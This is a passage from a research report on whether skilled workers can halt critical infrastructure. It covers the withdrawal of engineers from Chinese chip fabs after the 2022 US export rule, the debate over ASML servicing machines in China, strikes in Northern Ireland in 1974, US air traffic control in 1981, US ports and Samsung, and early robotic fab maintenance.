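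| Large training run with automatic restarts | 10 to 18 days | A fault needs an engineer | Inferred from two Meta runs |
| Training with 5% spare servers | 1 to 2.5 months | Spares run out and training slows | Inferred from IBM's failure rates |
| Cooling and power equipment inside a site | About 4 months | Part of the site shuts down | Inferred from an invented example |
| Network, storage and power at Delta | 5 months | The whole system needs a restart | Measured, with staff present |
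| Servers that run separate copies of a model | Over a year | 54–78% of capacity is left after one year | Inferred from IBM's failure rates |
| Sealed underwater servers | Over 2 years | More than 99% still work after two years | Measured, with nobody on site |
| Large transformer | Years to decades | The site loses a power supply | Inferred from typical lifetimes |

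## When foreign engineers were withdrawn from Chinese chip plants

In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting China's most advanced fabs without a licence. Within days, American equipment makers began pulling engineers out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a memory-chip maker in Wuhan. This is the closest case to an experiment on what a fab loses when specialised workers leave. But the United States cut off machines, parts and software at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much damage the loss of the engineers did.

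### The rule and the toolmakers' orders

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China. Support included servicing a machine, shipping one or arranging for somebody else to do either. The rule covered even foreign machines outside the usual reach of American export law, so an American engineer couldn't avoid it by working on Japanese equipment.

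The rule applied to fabs making storage memory with 128 or more layers, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, or processors at about 16 nanometres or below. Officials would normally refuse a licence, but they would consider applications case by case if the plant belonged to a company from the United States or certain friendly countries. The controls on machines took effect on 7 October and the control on people on 12 October, too close together to measure their effects separately.

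Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing staff from Yangtze Memory (YMTC) that week or preparing to. It wasn't clear which restriction prompted the withdrawals, because the United States had also just put YMTC on its "unverified list", which limits a company's access to American technology.

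According to S&P Global, KLA stopped servicing Chinese production lines that made advanced chips, and Lam told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. ASML gave its US staff the same instruction while it worked out which fabs the rule affected. EMSNow's *ASML Tells Employees to Stop Servicing Chinese Customers* quotes ASML's internal email, which covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as American citizens. The email didn't cover ASML's staff elsewhere, so the company could still send Dutch or Chinese engineers.

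The rule also affected Americans who worked for Chinese companies. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop development work immediately, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, stepped down just before the rule appeared, and several senior American staff who had helped develop its manufacturing process resigned afterwards, according to TrendForce. YMTC therefore lost some of its own experts as well as its suppliers' engineers.

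### YMTC

Many people expected severe damage. eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* predicted a significant loss of productivity in fabs that lost their lithography support. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reported that YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks, but might have nobody qualified to install them. If its own staff couldn't do the work, it would eventually have to reduce or stop production.

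YMTC did shrink at first. It cut its orders from Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, by up to 70% in about four months, according to the South China Morning Post. A fab that loses its American suppliers won't necessarily buy more Chinese machines, because a production line needs every type of machine, and there is little point in buying Chinese cleaning tools for a line that will have no etching tools.

Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff* reported that YMTC was also cutting up to 10% of its workforce. The American rule may not have been the main cause. Clarke pointed out that there was a glut of memory chips at the time and that Micron was planning to cut about 10% of its staff too.

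The effect on growth is clearer. YMTC's market share had been rising, but progress faltered in the second half of 2023, about a year after the engineers left. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, attributed the slowdown mainly to YMTC's inability to add capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*. Tom's Hardware also reports that foreign toolmakers had completely stopped servicing machines at the Wuhan site, leaving YMTC without outside help to install, calibrate or maintain them.

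YMTC kept making chips after the withdrawal. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reports that by September 2024 it had introduced products with 232 layers, above the 128-layer limit, and was using more Chinese equipment. It had already been preparing chips with about 200 layers when the engineers left, so these products are better evidence that it could finish existing work than that it could develop a new generation alone. TechPowerUp reports that YMTC also released chips with 120 layers, deliberately below the limit, while its researchers worked on designs with over 300.

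### SMIC and CXMT

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had faced American restrictions since 2020. In August 2023, less than a year after the new rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made. By late 2026 SMIC was also making AI processors for Huawei, including the Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

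SMIC makes these chips on DUV machines because ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. To print the finest patterns with DUV, a fab has to expose the same layer several times, and each exposure adds another chance of error. Industry insiders put the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that rate, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

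The lack of EUV machines explains much of this, but perhaps not all. TSMC also made its first 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines, in 2018, and sold them in large numbers. SMIC's engineers had less experience and less help from suppliers, which may also have lowered their yield.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, kept its process slightly above the 18-nanometre limit so that it could expand without breaking the rule. TechPowerUp reported that CXMT's plant in Hefei was processing 100,000 wafers a month and that the company planned to add 40,000 by the end of 2024.

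CXMT was planning to grow by 40% while YMTC was struggling to grow at all. By staying outside the limit, CXMT could still get both foreign machines and foreign engineers. Comparing the two companies therefore gives some idea of the combined effect of having machines and engineers, but not of the effect of either alone.

### How far the engineers' departure can be separated from the other losses

The four things YMTC lost would have hurt it at different times:

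| Loss | When it would hurt | Main substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers' engineers | At once for half-installed machines; within weeks or months for running ones | The fab's own staff; local engineers |
| New machines | When the fab tried to expand | Chinese machines |
| Spare parts | When stocks ran out | Stockpiles; other suppliers |
| Software and technical data | At the next upgrade or difficult fault | Unclear |

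Existing production lines don't need new machines, so if their output had collapsed, the cause would have been a shortage of engineers, parts or software. Expansion needs new machines as well as those three, and YMTC had most trouble expanding. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* reports that the company couldn't even get machines it had already paid for. More engineers couldn't have made up for machines that never arrived, so the missing machines were probably the main reason growth stalled.

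For the existing lines, the removal test gives an upper limit. Let L_E be the share of output lost because of the engineers' departure alone, and L_all the share lost because of all four cuts. Extra machines, parts and software would hardly have reduced output, so

L_E ≤ L_all.

YMTC's existing lines seem to have kept running, so L_all was well below 1, and L_E can't have been higher than L_all. A more precise figure would require YMTC's yields over this period, which nobody outside the company seems to have published. The limit covers only the people who left. Thousands of Chinese engineers and technicians stayed, and the result would surely have been very different if they had left too.

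An accident at SMIC in early 2025 comes closest to isolating the effect of missing engineers. SMIC had forecast first-quarter revenue growth of 6–8%, but revenue grew by only 1.8%. According to the market-information firm SMM, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the shortfall to an unexpected event during annual maintenance, which reduced precision and yield, and to some new equipment that turned out to need improvement.

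The Tom's Hardware article *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* connects both problems to the restrictions. American toolmakers can't service their advanced machines in China, so SMIC's engineers do some of the maintenance without formal qualifications for it. The article also suggests that toolmakers had skipped some of the usual tests to deliver machines faster. The connection to the restrictions is plausible, but Zhao didn't blame the foreign engineers' absence, and fabs with full supplier support also have accidents.

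Even if the foreign engineers' absence explains the whole shortfall, SMIC lost only about 4–6% of one quarter's revenue, though it expected some of the effect to continue into the next quarter. It shipped 15% more wafers than in the previous quarter, but revenue per wafer fell by about 11%. SMIC evidently recovered well enough to keep investing, since TrendForce reports that it spent $8.1 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, more than planned.

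### Who did the work instead

Stockpiles gave the fabs time. One of Bloomberg's sources expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stored components. Chinese companies have since stockpiled whole machines too. YMTC and CXMT have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

Most of the skilled people never left China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese field service engineers locally and often use subcontractors. If the companies had to leave, these engineers could keep repairing the same machines for another employer, probably for higher pay. The few specialists who travel from the Netherlands and other countries for difficult jobs would be harder to replace.

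American companies had local staff too. Lam had almost 1,000 employees in China at the end of 2020. After the rule took effect, it began laying some of them off and paid them a basic wage in the meantime, Yuan reported on the Chinese trade site JW Insights. A Chinese fab that wanted to hire people who knew Lam's machines could presumably find them easily.

Parts may be a bigger obstacle than labour. DUV machines get their light from excimer lasers, which wear out, and even a good engineer can't repair a machine without the right laser. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton make them. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply replacements, and ChinaTalk says that unauthorised dealers in machine parts are common.

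Chinese equipment makers took longer to fill the gap. Their share of equipment sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the broker Bernstein cited in the Hindustan Times article. They are strongest in etching and deposition. Fuller, who studies China's chip industry, says the government helped by announcing a $143 billion fund to reduce dependence on foreign equipment. In early 2023 the government said the cost of the pandemic had forced it to scale the fund back, but Fuller suspects this may have been a feint.

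So the replacement time, R, differed for each loss. The fabs could use their own staff immediately, with some loss of quality. They could probably hire local service engineers within months. New Chinese machines took years, and in lithography they are only now beginning to appear.

### Former ASML engineers and China's own lithography machines

China has also recruited people who know how to build lithography machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. A team of former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. As of December 2025, the prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

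The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Those dates are three to five years after the prototype's completion. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips in 2019. The comparison favours the Chinese project, because its dates are only targets and it can copy a design that already works. But if the project comes close to those dates, hiring experienced people will have saved it a great deal of time.

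Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many were recently retired Chinese-born engineers. China's wider recruitment drive for chip experts offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000, plus help with buying a home. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues in the laboratory who were also using false names.

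ASML could do little to stop them, because the confidentiality agreements its employees sign are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing with government support.

The project is also training about 100 recent graduates, who take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. Those who succeed get a bonus. A camera above each desk films the work, which records some tacit knowledge, as ASML's work on its own ageing machines does.

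The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. Its main weakness is the optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss in Germany. ASML's former staff may know what the mirrors have to do without knowing how to make them. The team has also depended on components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, so recruitment has not ended its reliance on foreign suppliers.

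DUV is further along. Potkin reported in July 2026 (*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*) that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Aishengna had taken over teams from two Chinese lithography companies. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT.

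Those 25 machines would equal about 7% of the at least 340 DUV machines that Chinese fabs already have. They also need further testing and are far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan noted that a fab needs a machine to stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, which a few early models can't demonstrate. In December 2026 Aishengna was still only a "lithography hopeful", according to the Hindustan Times article. For now, Chinese fabs have to keep their ASML machines working.

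### Should ASML be allowed to service machines in China?

The American rule left a large gap, because the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs. The United States had already asked the Dutch in April 2024 to stop. PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* quotes Paul Triolo, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought a ban would "inexorably degrade" the machines while their owners struggled to keep them running.

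In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would press allies to adopt American restrictions. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) says the bill covers all immersion DUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says a second part names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. The original bill would also have restricted servicing, spare parts and technical support for machines these five companies already owned. Allies would have 150 days to match the controls before the United States imposed them on foreign companies whose products use American technology.

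Estimates of what a service ban would do vary widely. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think all the machines would stop working within a year, but doubts that the fabs would stop completely. IO+ says yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. These times are much longer than the days or weeks an EUV machine might run with no engineers at all, partly because the fabs would keep their own staff and could hire others.

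YMTC's experience supports the more cautious estimates, since it was still operating years after losing American support. But most of the machines it had to maintain by itself were for etching, deposition and inspection. Chinese companies are weakest in lithography, so a ban on ASML's engineers could do more harm than the 2022 withdrawal did.

A ban could also help Aishengna. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography expert quoted in the Hindustan Times article, expects that Aishengna would hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. A ban would remove the reason those engineers now have to stay with ASML and protect its secrets.

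The Dutch government told Politico in November 2026 that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It wants to decide on exports itself, case by case, and fears that a ban would harm European industry and speed up China's development of its own machines. The EU supports the Dutch government, and its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should coordinate their controls rather than have them imposed (TV3, *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*).

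ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full service ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14–15%. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the service revenue at stake as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or only 3–4% of ASML's sales. Dassen's figure probably includes lost sales of new machines, since few fabs would buy one that its maker couldn't maintain. ASML might also face penalties in China, which has adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

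The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. They had also softened the servicing provision, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would no longer be banned from doing so outright. The effect on Chinese fabs would depend on how often officials granted permission.

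### Whose leverage was it?

Engineers left YMTC in 2022 because their government had made their work illegal without a licence and their employers told them to stop, not because they had gone on strike. Some may have approved and others may have been sorry to go, but their opinions did not affect the outcome. The withdrawal shows that a government can use skilled labour as a chokepoint, but it is much weaker evidence that the workers could do so themselves.

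Three rival companies withdrew staff from the same customer in the same week. The engineers could hardly have organised that themselves, but the government only had to publish a rule and threaten to punish anyone who broke it.

The rule also prevented the employers from looking for substitutes. If Applied Materials' engineers had refused to go to Wuhan for reasons of their own, the company would have wanted to send others, because it expected the loss of business under the rules to cut its sales by about $400 million, or 6%, in a single quarter. The rule made sending replacements illegal, so YMTC was left to find substitutes itself.

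Even with these advantages, the United States didn't stop Chinese companies from making advanced chips. It could order Americans to leave, but not the Chinese engineers who worked beside them, and it had not persuaded the Netherlands or Japan to withdraw their own engineers.

Of the engineers, the ASML veterans who went to Shenzhen had the most obvious personal bargaining power. Their rare knowledge earned them huge bonuses, but they gained by offering their skills rather than withholding them. They worked under false names and couldn't tell outsiders what they were building, and China kept control of the project even though it needed them badly.

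## Strikes and mass dismissals in essential infrastructure

In May 1974, power-station workers in Northern Ireland stopped work for a cause of their own, unlike the engineers who left Yangtze Memory's fab in 2022, who were following orders. Within two weeks, the strikers had helped bring down the region's government.

### Northern Ireland, 1974 and 1977

The organisers, a small group of Protestant trade unionists called the Ulster Workers' Council, wanted to end the Executive, in which Protestant and Catholic parties shared power. They also opposed the Sunningdale Agreement, which would have given the Republic of Ireland a say in running the region.

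On the first morning of the strike, 15 May, an overwhelming majority of people went to work, according to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994). But the Council had supporters in the power stations. Four-hour power cuts began at 7am, according to The Irish News, and several large factories had closed by lunchtime. Anderson puts the electricity supply at 60% of normal by then. The grid had no stock to draw on, so the time to failure, F, was a matter of hours. Nobody seems to have recorded how many power workers took part.

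Many other people stayed at home out of fear. Paramilitary groups put up barricades and threatened those who tried to work, and Time's *Northern Ireland* reports that a gang murdered two Catholic brothers who had kept their pub open. The number of absent workers is therefore a poor guide to how many supported the strike.

By 20 May the power stations were supplying about 40% of the normal load, according to the Department of Commerce's review, *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), or a third, according to Melaugh's *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*. The strikers had promised to spare homes and farms, but the electricity service could not send power only to them. Petrol was easier to ration, and the strikers issued permits to people they considered essential.

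The government planned to replace the power workers with soldiers, who would do the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while the stations' technical managers ran the equipment. The Army had troops ready at 48 hours' notice. But managers at the Belfast and Ballylumford stations signed a declaration that they would stop work if the soldiers moved in. The heads of the electricity service then advised that troops and senior managers couldn't run the system by themselves. After the strike, the Army estimated that training soldiers for every vital job would take at least two years and might still not be enough. The managers' refusal had raised the replacement time, R, from two days to at least two years.

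On 27 May soldiers took over 21 petrol stations, and the strikers announced that Ballylumford would close at midnight. A total blackout would have stopped the pumps at water and sewage plants. Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, resigned on 28 May after the British minister responsible for the region refused to meet the strikers' representatives. The Executive collapsed, and Britain went back to governing Northern Ireland directly.

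Three years later, another group of Protestant politicians and paramilitaries tried to repeat this success, demanding tougher action against the IRA and a return to majority rule. Lynn and Melaugh write in *United Unionist Action Council (UUAC) Strike (1977)* that Ballylumford supplied about two-thirds of the region's electricity, but its workers refused to join unless other industries clearly supported the strike. The power stayed on, most large employers kept operating, and the organisers gave up after 11 days.

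The Ballylumford workers had about as much positional power in 1977 as in 1974, but they were less willing to use it. A BBC poll found that 78% of people opposed the 1977 strike, and Lynn points out that the main unionist party and the Orange Order, a large Protestant society, were also against it. Threats by paramilitaries seem to have made the workers less willing to join.

The British government had also prepared better, sending 1,200 extra soldiers in advance. It is unclear whether they could have run the power stations, because the power workers stayed at their posts. NZPA's *Last-minute bid to halt strike* reported that military experts were ready to run the stations, but the defence secretary warned that the Army might be unable to maintain essential services.

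### American air traffic controllers, 1981

On 3 August 1981 about 11,400 of America's 17,272 air traffic controllers went on strike, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. They wanted higher pay and a shorter working week. Their union's leaders had agreed a deal in June that included pay rises of up to 11%, but the members rejected it, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*.

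The walkout initially grounded about 35% of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights, according to Airways. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then dismissed those who stayed out and barred them from being rehired. Only 440 got their jobs back on appeal.

The government had prepared a detailed strike plan long in advance. The article *More Than a Labor Dispute* lists the replacements as about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined the strike and 900 military controllers. Within two days they had restored air traffic to about 75% of normal. The NTSB studied the system in August and September and put its capacity at 75% to 83% of the airlines' earlier schedules.

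About 5,900 people were therefore handling at least three-quarters of the traffic that 17,272 had handled before. In the removal test's terms, losing two-thirds of the controllers reduced output by about a fifth, so the critical refusal share must have been higher than two-thirds, at least for a reduced service. But this was an emergency arrangement, with flights restricted and support staff helping the controllers, so it doesn't show that most of the strikers had been unnecessary.

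The workforce took far longer to recover than the flights did. The government began hiring on 17 August, but six years later fewer controllers were handling considerably more traffic than before the strike, according to *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) by GAO, Congress's auditors. GAO's *Aviation Safety* reported 10,800 fully qualified controllers in September 1990, still about 2,400 below the pre-strike level. About 45% of trainees were failing. In October 1991 the system was still about 700 controllers short of its overall target of 18,300, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

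So the controllers were right to think that their skills were hard to replace. R was more than nine years for restoring the same number of fully qualified people. But it was only two days for restoring a service that the government and most passengers could tolerate, and the government could wait for the rest.

### Why one strike succeeded and the other failed

| | Northern Ireland, 1974 | Air traffic control, 1981 |
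|---|---|---|
| Time to failure | Hours | Hours |
| Time to restore a tolerable service without the strikers | Over 2 years, by the Army's estimate | 2 days |
| Output after the first week | 33–40% of normal | 75–83% of normal |
| Managers and supervisors | Refused to work with the soldiers | Did the strikers' jobs |
| Public | Growing support among Protestants | Blamed the union |
| Government | Unprepared and hesitant | Had a plan and dismissed the strikers |
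| Outcome | The Executive fell | The strikers lost their jobs |

R explains the difference between the two cases, since both groups had a great deal of positional power and F was short in both. John Womack's warning that a government could find replacements within a week if workers lacked public sympathy fits 1981 well. In 1974 the British government had 16,500 troops in Northern Ireland, but it couldn't find people who knew how to run the power stations.

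Public support mattered partly because it affected R. The people best able to replace strikers are usually their supervisors and colleagues, and in 1981 thousands of them kept working. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* cites the view that passengers blamed the union for the disruption. In Belfast, the managers initially opposed the strike but were unwilling to help soldiers break it. Their motives were probably mixed, since some had reason to fear the paramilitaries.

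When a strike affects everyone, how long strikers can hold out, H, also depends on how long the public will tolerate the strike. The mild weather and long daylight of May made the power cuts easier for households to bear. Harry Murray, one of the strike's leaders, told Anderson that he had considered the length of the nights when he chose the date. People might have turned against the same strike much sooner in January.

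The state's resolve is harder to separate from its options. Reagan could dismiss the controllers because most flights were running again. Britain had nobody to replace the power workers if it dismissed them. It also had less to lose by giving way, because the Executive fell rather than the British government. Melaugh nonetheless calls the British government's response "shambolic", and gives Protestants' deep sense of alienation as the most important reason for the strike's success.

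### Dockworkers who bargained over automation

In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, wanted a 77% pay rise over six years and a ban on automated machinery. Container traffic stopped the same day and dozens of ships were soon waiting offshore, but shops could sell from stock. The employers made no serious attempt to replace the dockworkers. President Biden could have asked a court to order them back to work for 80 days, but he refused.

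After three days the employers offered a 62% raise, and the dockers went back to work while the two sides negotiated over automation. They reached agreement in January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed, and union members overwhelmingly approved the contract the following month. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may introduce some semi-automated equipment, including cranes, but only with guarantees about jobs.

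The dockers used their leverage to slow down a technology that could have reduced it. A strike at fully automated terminals would probably do less damage, because the remaining staff could keep more of the cargo moving. But the contract runs only until September 2030 and doesn't prevent automation at ports elsewhere. The dockers also had unusual political help from Donald Trump, who publicly supported their position on automation shortly before returning to office. As a result, neither he nor the outgoing president seemed likely to intervene on the employers' side.

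### Samsung's chip plants

Samsung had its first large strike in July 2024. About 6,000 workers took part, according to AFP's *Union calls strike at South Korea chip giant Samsung Electronics* (2026). Samsung said that production continued normally, and the strikers returned in early August without a pay deal.

By early 2026 the AI boom had raised Samsung's quarterly operating profit eightfold to 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion), according to AP's *Samsung's Union Puts off Strike After Reaching Wage Deal with Company*. Samsung capped workers' bonuses at half their annual salary, whereas SK Hynix had agreed in 2025 to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses. Samsung's union wanted the company to abolish the cap and put 15% of its operating profit into bonuses.

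According to *Samsung workers rally, call for larger share of AI profits* (Turki, 2026), about 40,000 Samsung workers joined a rally on 23 April. Many then skipped the night shift. The union said output on that shift fell by 18% for memory and 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs (*Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay*, Reuters, 2026). Over eight hours, that equals a loss of about 1.4 hours of normal memory production and 4.6 hours of normal foundry production.

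These are the only output figures from any of the Samsung disputes, and they come from a union with an interest in showing that its members were needed. If the figures are right, the memory lines kept most of their output during a night when many people were missing. Those lines may be more automated, or fewer memory workers may have stayed away. One shift is too short to show what would happen as maintenance fell behind.

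The union then called an 18-day strike from 21 May, and its lawyer expected about 50,500 people to take part. Forecasts of the damage differed enormously:

| Source of forecast | Expected effect of the 18-day strike |
|---|---|
| TrendForce | Memory production stays at full capacity because of automation |
| JPMorgan | More than 4 trillion won in lost revenue |
| Industry observers | 20–30 trillion won in losses |
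| South Korea's prime minister | Up to 100 trillion won in economic damage |

Fortune (2026) reported JPMorgan's estimate, and Financial News (2026) reported the one from industry observers. TrendForce's forecast looks too optimistic given the union's 18% figure, though TrendForce was right to expect more trouble outside memory. At its first-quarter rate, Samsung would earn about 11 trillion won in 18 days, so losses of 20–30 trillion won would require damage lasting well beyond the strike. The prime minister's figure was based on Samsung having to scrap chips already in production, according to Engadget's *Samsung union suspends strike after reaching tentative deal on bonuses*.

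A court removed much of that threat before the strike began. It ordered the unions to prevent production materials from deteriorating and to keep safety and damage-prevention work at normal levels. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) gives the penalty as 100 million won ($72,000) a day for each of the two main unions, or about $3 a day per striker. Union leaders would also have to pay 10 million won a day each. If the unions had obeyed, the strike would have shown how a fab runs with fewer people, but not how long it can run unattended.

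According to media reports, Samsung executives told the union that some customers might stop accepting deliveries during a strike because they couldn't be sure of the chips' quality. Keeping the machines running might therefore not have been enough for those customers. If an automated line needs people to vouch for its output, those people still have some leverage.

The unions called off the strike just over an hour before it was due to start, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics union calls off strike, puts wage deal to vote*. Samsung agreed to abolish the cap and set aside 10.5% of its operating profit for bonuses, and over 70% of voting members approved the deal, Newspim reported.

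Samsung had already offered 10% and a one-time payment, according to Bloomberg's *Samsung union shelves strike plan on tentative deal*. If first-quarter profits continued all year, the extra half percentage point would cost about 1.1 trillion won, while the union's full demand would have cost over 11 trillion won more than Samsung's offer. The threat of a strike probably helped produce the original offer too, but so did competition from SK Hynix, which some Samsung staff had left to join.

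The chip workers gained from their position, but the deal also damaged the union that won it, which weakened their associational power somewhat. Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 members left because chip workers could receive up to 100 times as much as staff in the smartphone business. According to Fan's *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (2026), the union lost its majority status, which could further fragment future negotiations.

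A week later, a strike by South Korea's concrete drivers, a much less specialised group, reportedly stalled construction of new Samsung and SK Hynix fabs (Chen (2026), in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Like other stoppages by builders, it threatened only new capacity.

There seems to be no well-documented strike by the permanent staff of a large data centre, perhaps because they are well paid and divided among several employers.

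### Legal limits on strikes

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, accepts strike bans where a stoppage would endanger people's lives, safety or health. It counts electricity, water and air traffic control as essential services on this basis, but generally not ports. Governments that ban such strikes are supposed to offer workers impartial arbitration instead. A chip factory would be unlikely to qualify as essential under this test, but a data centre might if hospitals or emergency services depended on it.

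National laws differ, and they affect R as well as the right to strike. EBSCO's *Air Traffic Controllers Declare a Strike* explains that the controllers broke the law because American federal employees may not strike. Most private-sector workers in the United States, including those at power companies, may strike, but employers can permanently replace workers who strike over pay. South Korean law generally prevents employers from using outsiders to do strikers' work. However, the labour minister can order emergency arbitration if a dispute threatens the economy or daily life, which immediately bans industrial action for 30 days. The government threatened to use this power at Samsung, where the ban would have covered the entire planned 18-day strike.

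A legal ban on strikes depends on the government's ability to enforce it. The 1974 strikers defied a state of emergency and won because the authorities couldn't run the power stations without them. A ban can still discourage people from joining a strike, especially if they could lose their pensions or go to prison.

Many countries protect strikes over pay and working conditions but not purely political ones. A technician who refused to repair servers because of how the owner was using an AI system could have less legal protection than one who went on strike for a larger bonus.

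### Why famous strikes are a poor sample

People remember the 1974 and 1981 strikes because one brought down a government and more than 11,000 people lost their jobs in the other. Strikes that collapsed after a day and threats that an employer settled quietly attract less attention, so counting victories and defeats among famous cases can't give the probability that the next strike will succeed. The cases are more useful for showing how a strike can work or fail, though even then it is easy to choose examples that fit a theory.

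Most infrastructure strikes are also about pay. The controllers and Samsung's workers wanted more money, and the dockers wanted both money and limits on automation. Only the Northern Irish strikes were mainly political, and they concerned who should govern the region, not how the electricity was used.

Workers sometimes refuse work because of how a technology will be used. In 1974 workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to service jet engines for Chile's air force after a military coup. The engines stayed at the plant for four years, so the workers had some success in keeping them out of use, but the dictatorship lasted until 1990.

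An employer can settle a pay dispute by meeting the workers halfway, as Samsung did between 10% and 15%. Compromise is harder when the dispute is over whether to switch off an AI system. An owner who expected the system to be worth more than the lost output might endure a stoppage that, in a pay dispute, would have won workers a rise within days.

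## Trials and deployments of automated maintenance, repair and logistics

Samsung settled its pay dispute with its chip workers in May 2026, and by September it had formed a team to develop robots for its fabs. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that the robots would probably start with preventive maintenance, which means cleaning machines and replacing worn parts before anything fails. According to the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026), Samsung planned to choose partner firms by the end of the year, evaluate the robots in 2027 and use them from 2028.

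Fabs are among the most automated factories in the world, but people still do most of their maintenance. Machines are much better at some steps of a repair than at others.

### The steps of a repair

Someone or something has to detect the fault, diagnose the cause, bring the right part, open the equipment, replace the old part, recalibrate the equipment, and check that it works.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft repairs failed network links in its data centres. Software detects the fault and creates a repair ticket. A technician then pulls out the transceiver (a plug-in device that converts electrical signals to light and back), waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, a technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre. If that doesn't fix it,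 the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable and finally the network card or switch. Most physical repairs take days, but urgent ones take hours.

In this example, the technician finds the cause by trying one repair after another. Better diagnostic software would avoid some of those attempts, but a system that can't do physical work couldn't carry out any of the repairs.

Automation of the first two steps began much earlier than automation of the rest. Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues wrote in *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (2025, first submitted in 2017) that researchers had studied automatic fault diagnosis extensively but had left a gap in systems that carry out the repair. Most of the recent trials are attempts to fill that gap.

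A chain of steps also makes high demands on each one. If step i succeeds without human help with probability p_i, and the steps are independent, the share of repairs that need nobody is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

If a repair has six automated steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, 74% of repairs need no human help. At 99% success per step, the share rises to 94%. If people always do one of the steps, the share is zero, even if the other five work perfectly. The owner would still save a lot of labour, but couldn't leave the site unstaffed.

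### What fabs already do without people

Wafers travel through a modern fab in sealed pods that usually hold 25. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry each pod from one machine to the next and lower it onto a loading platform, where a robot arm takes out the wafers. Software routes the pods. People rarely carry wafers in a large fab, but according to ETNews they still maintain the machines, supply the parts and look after the building.

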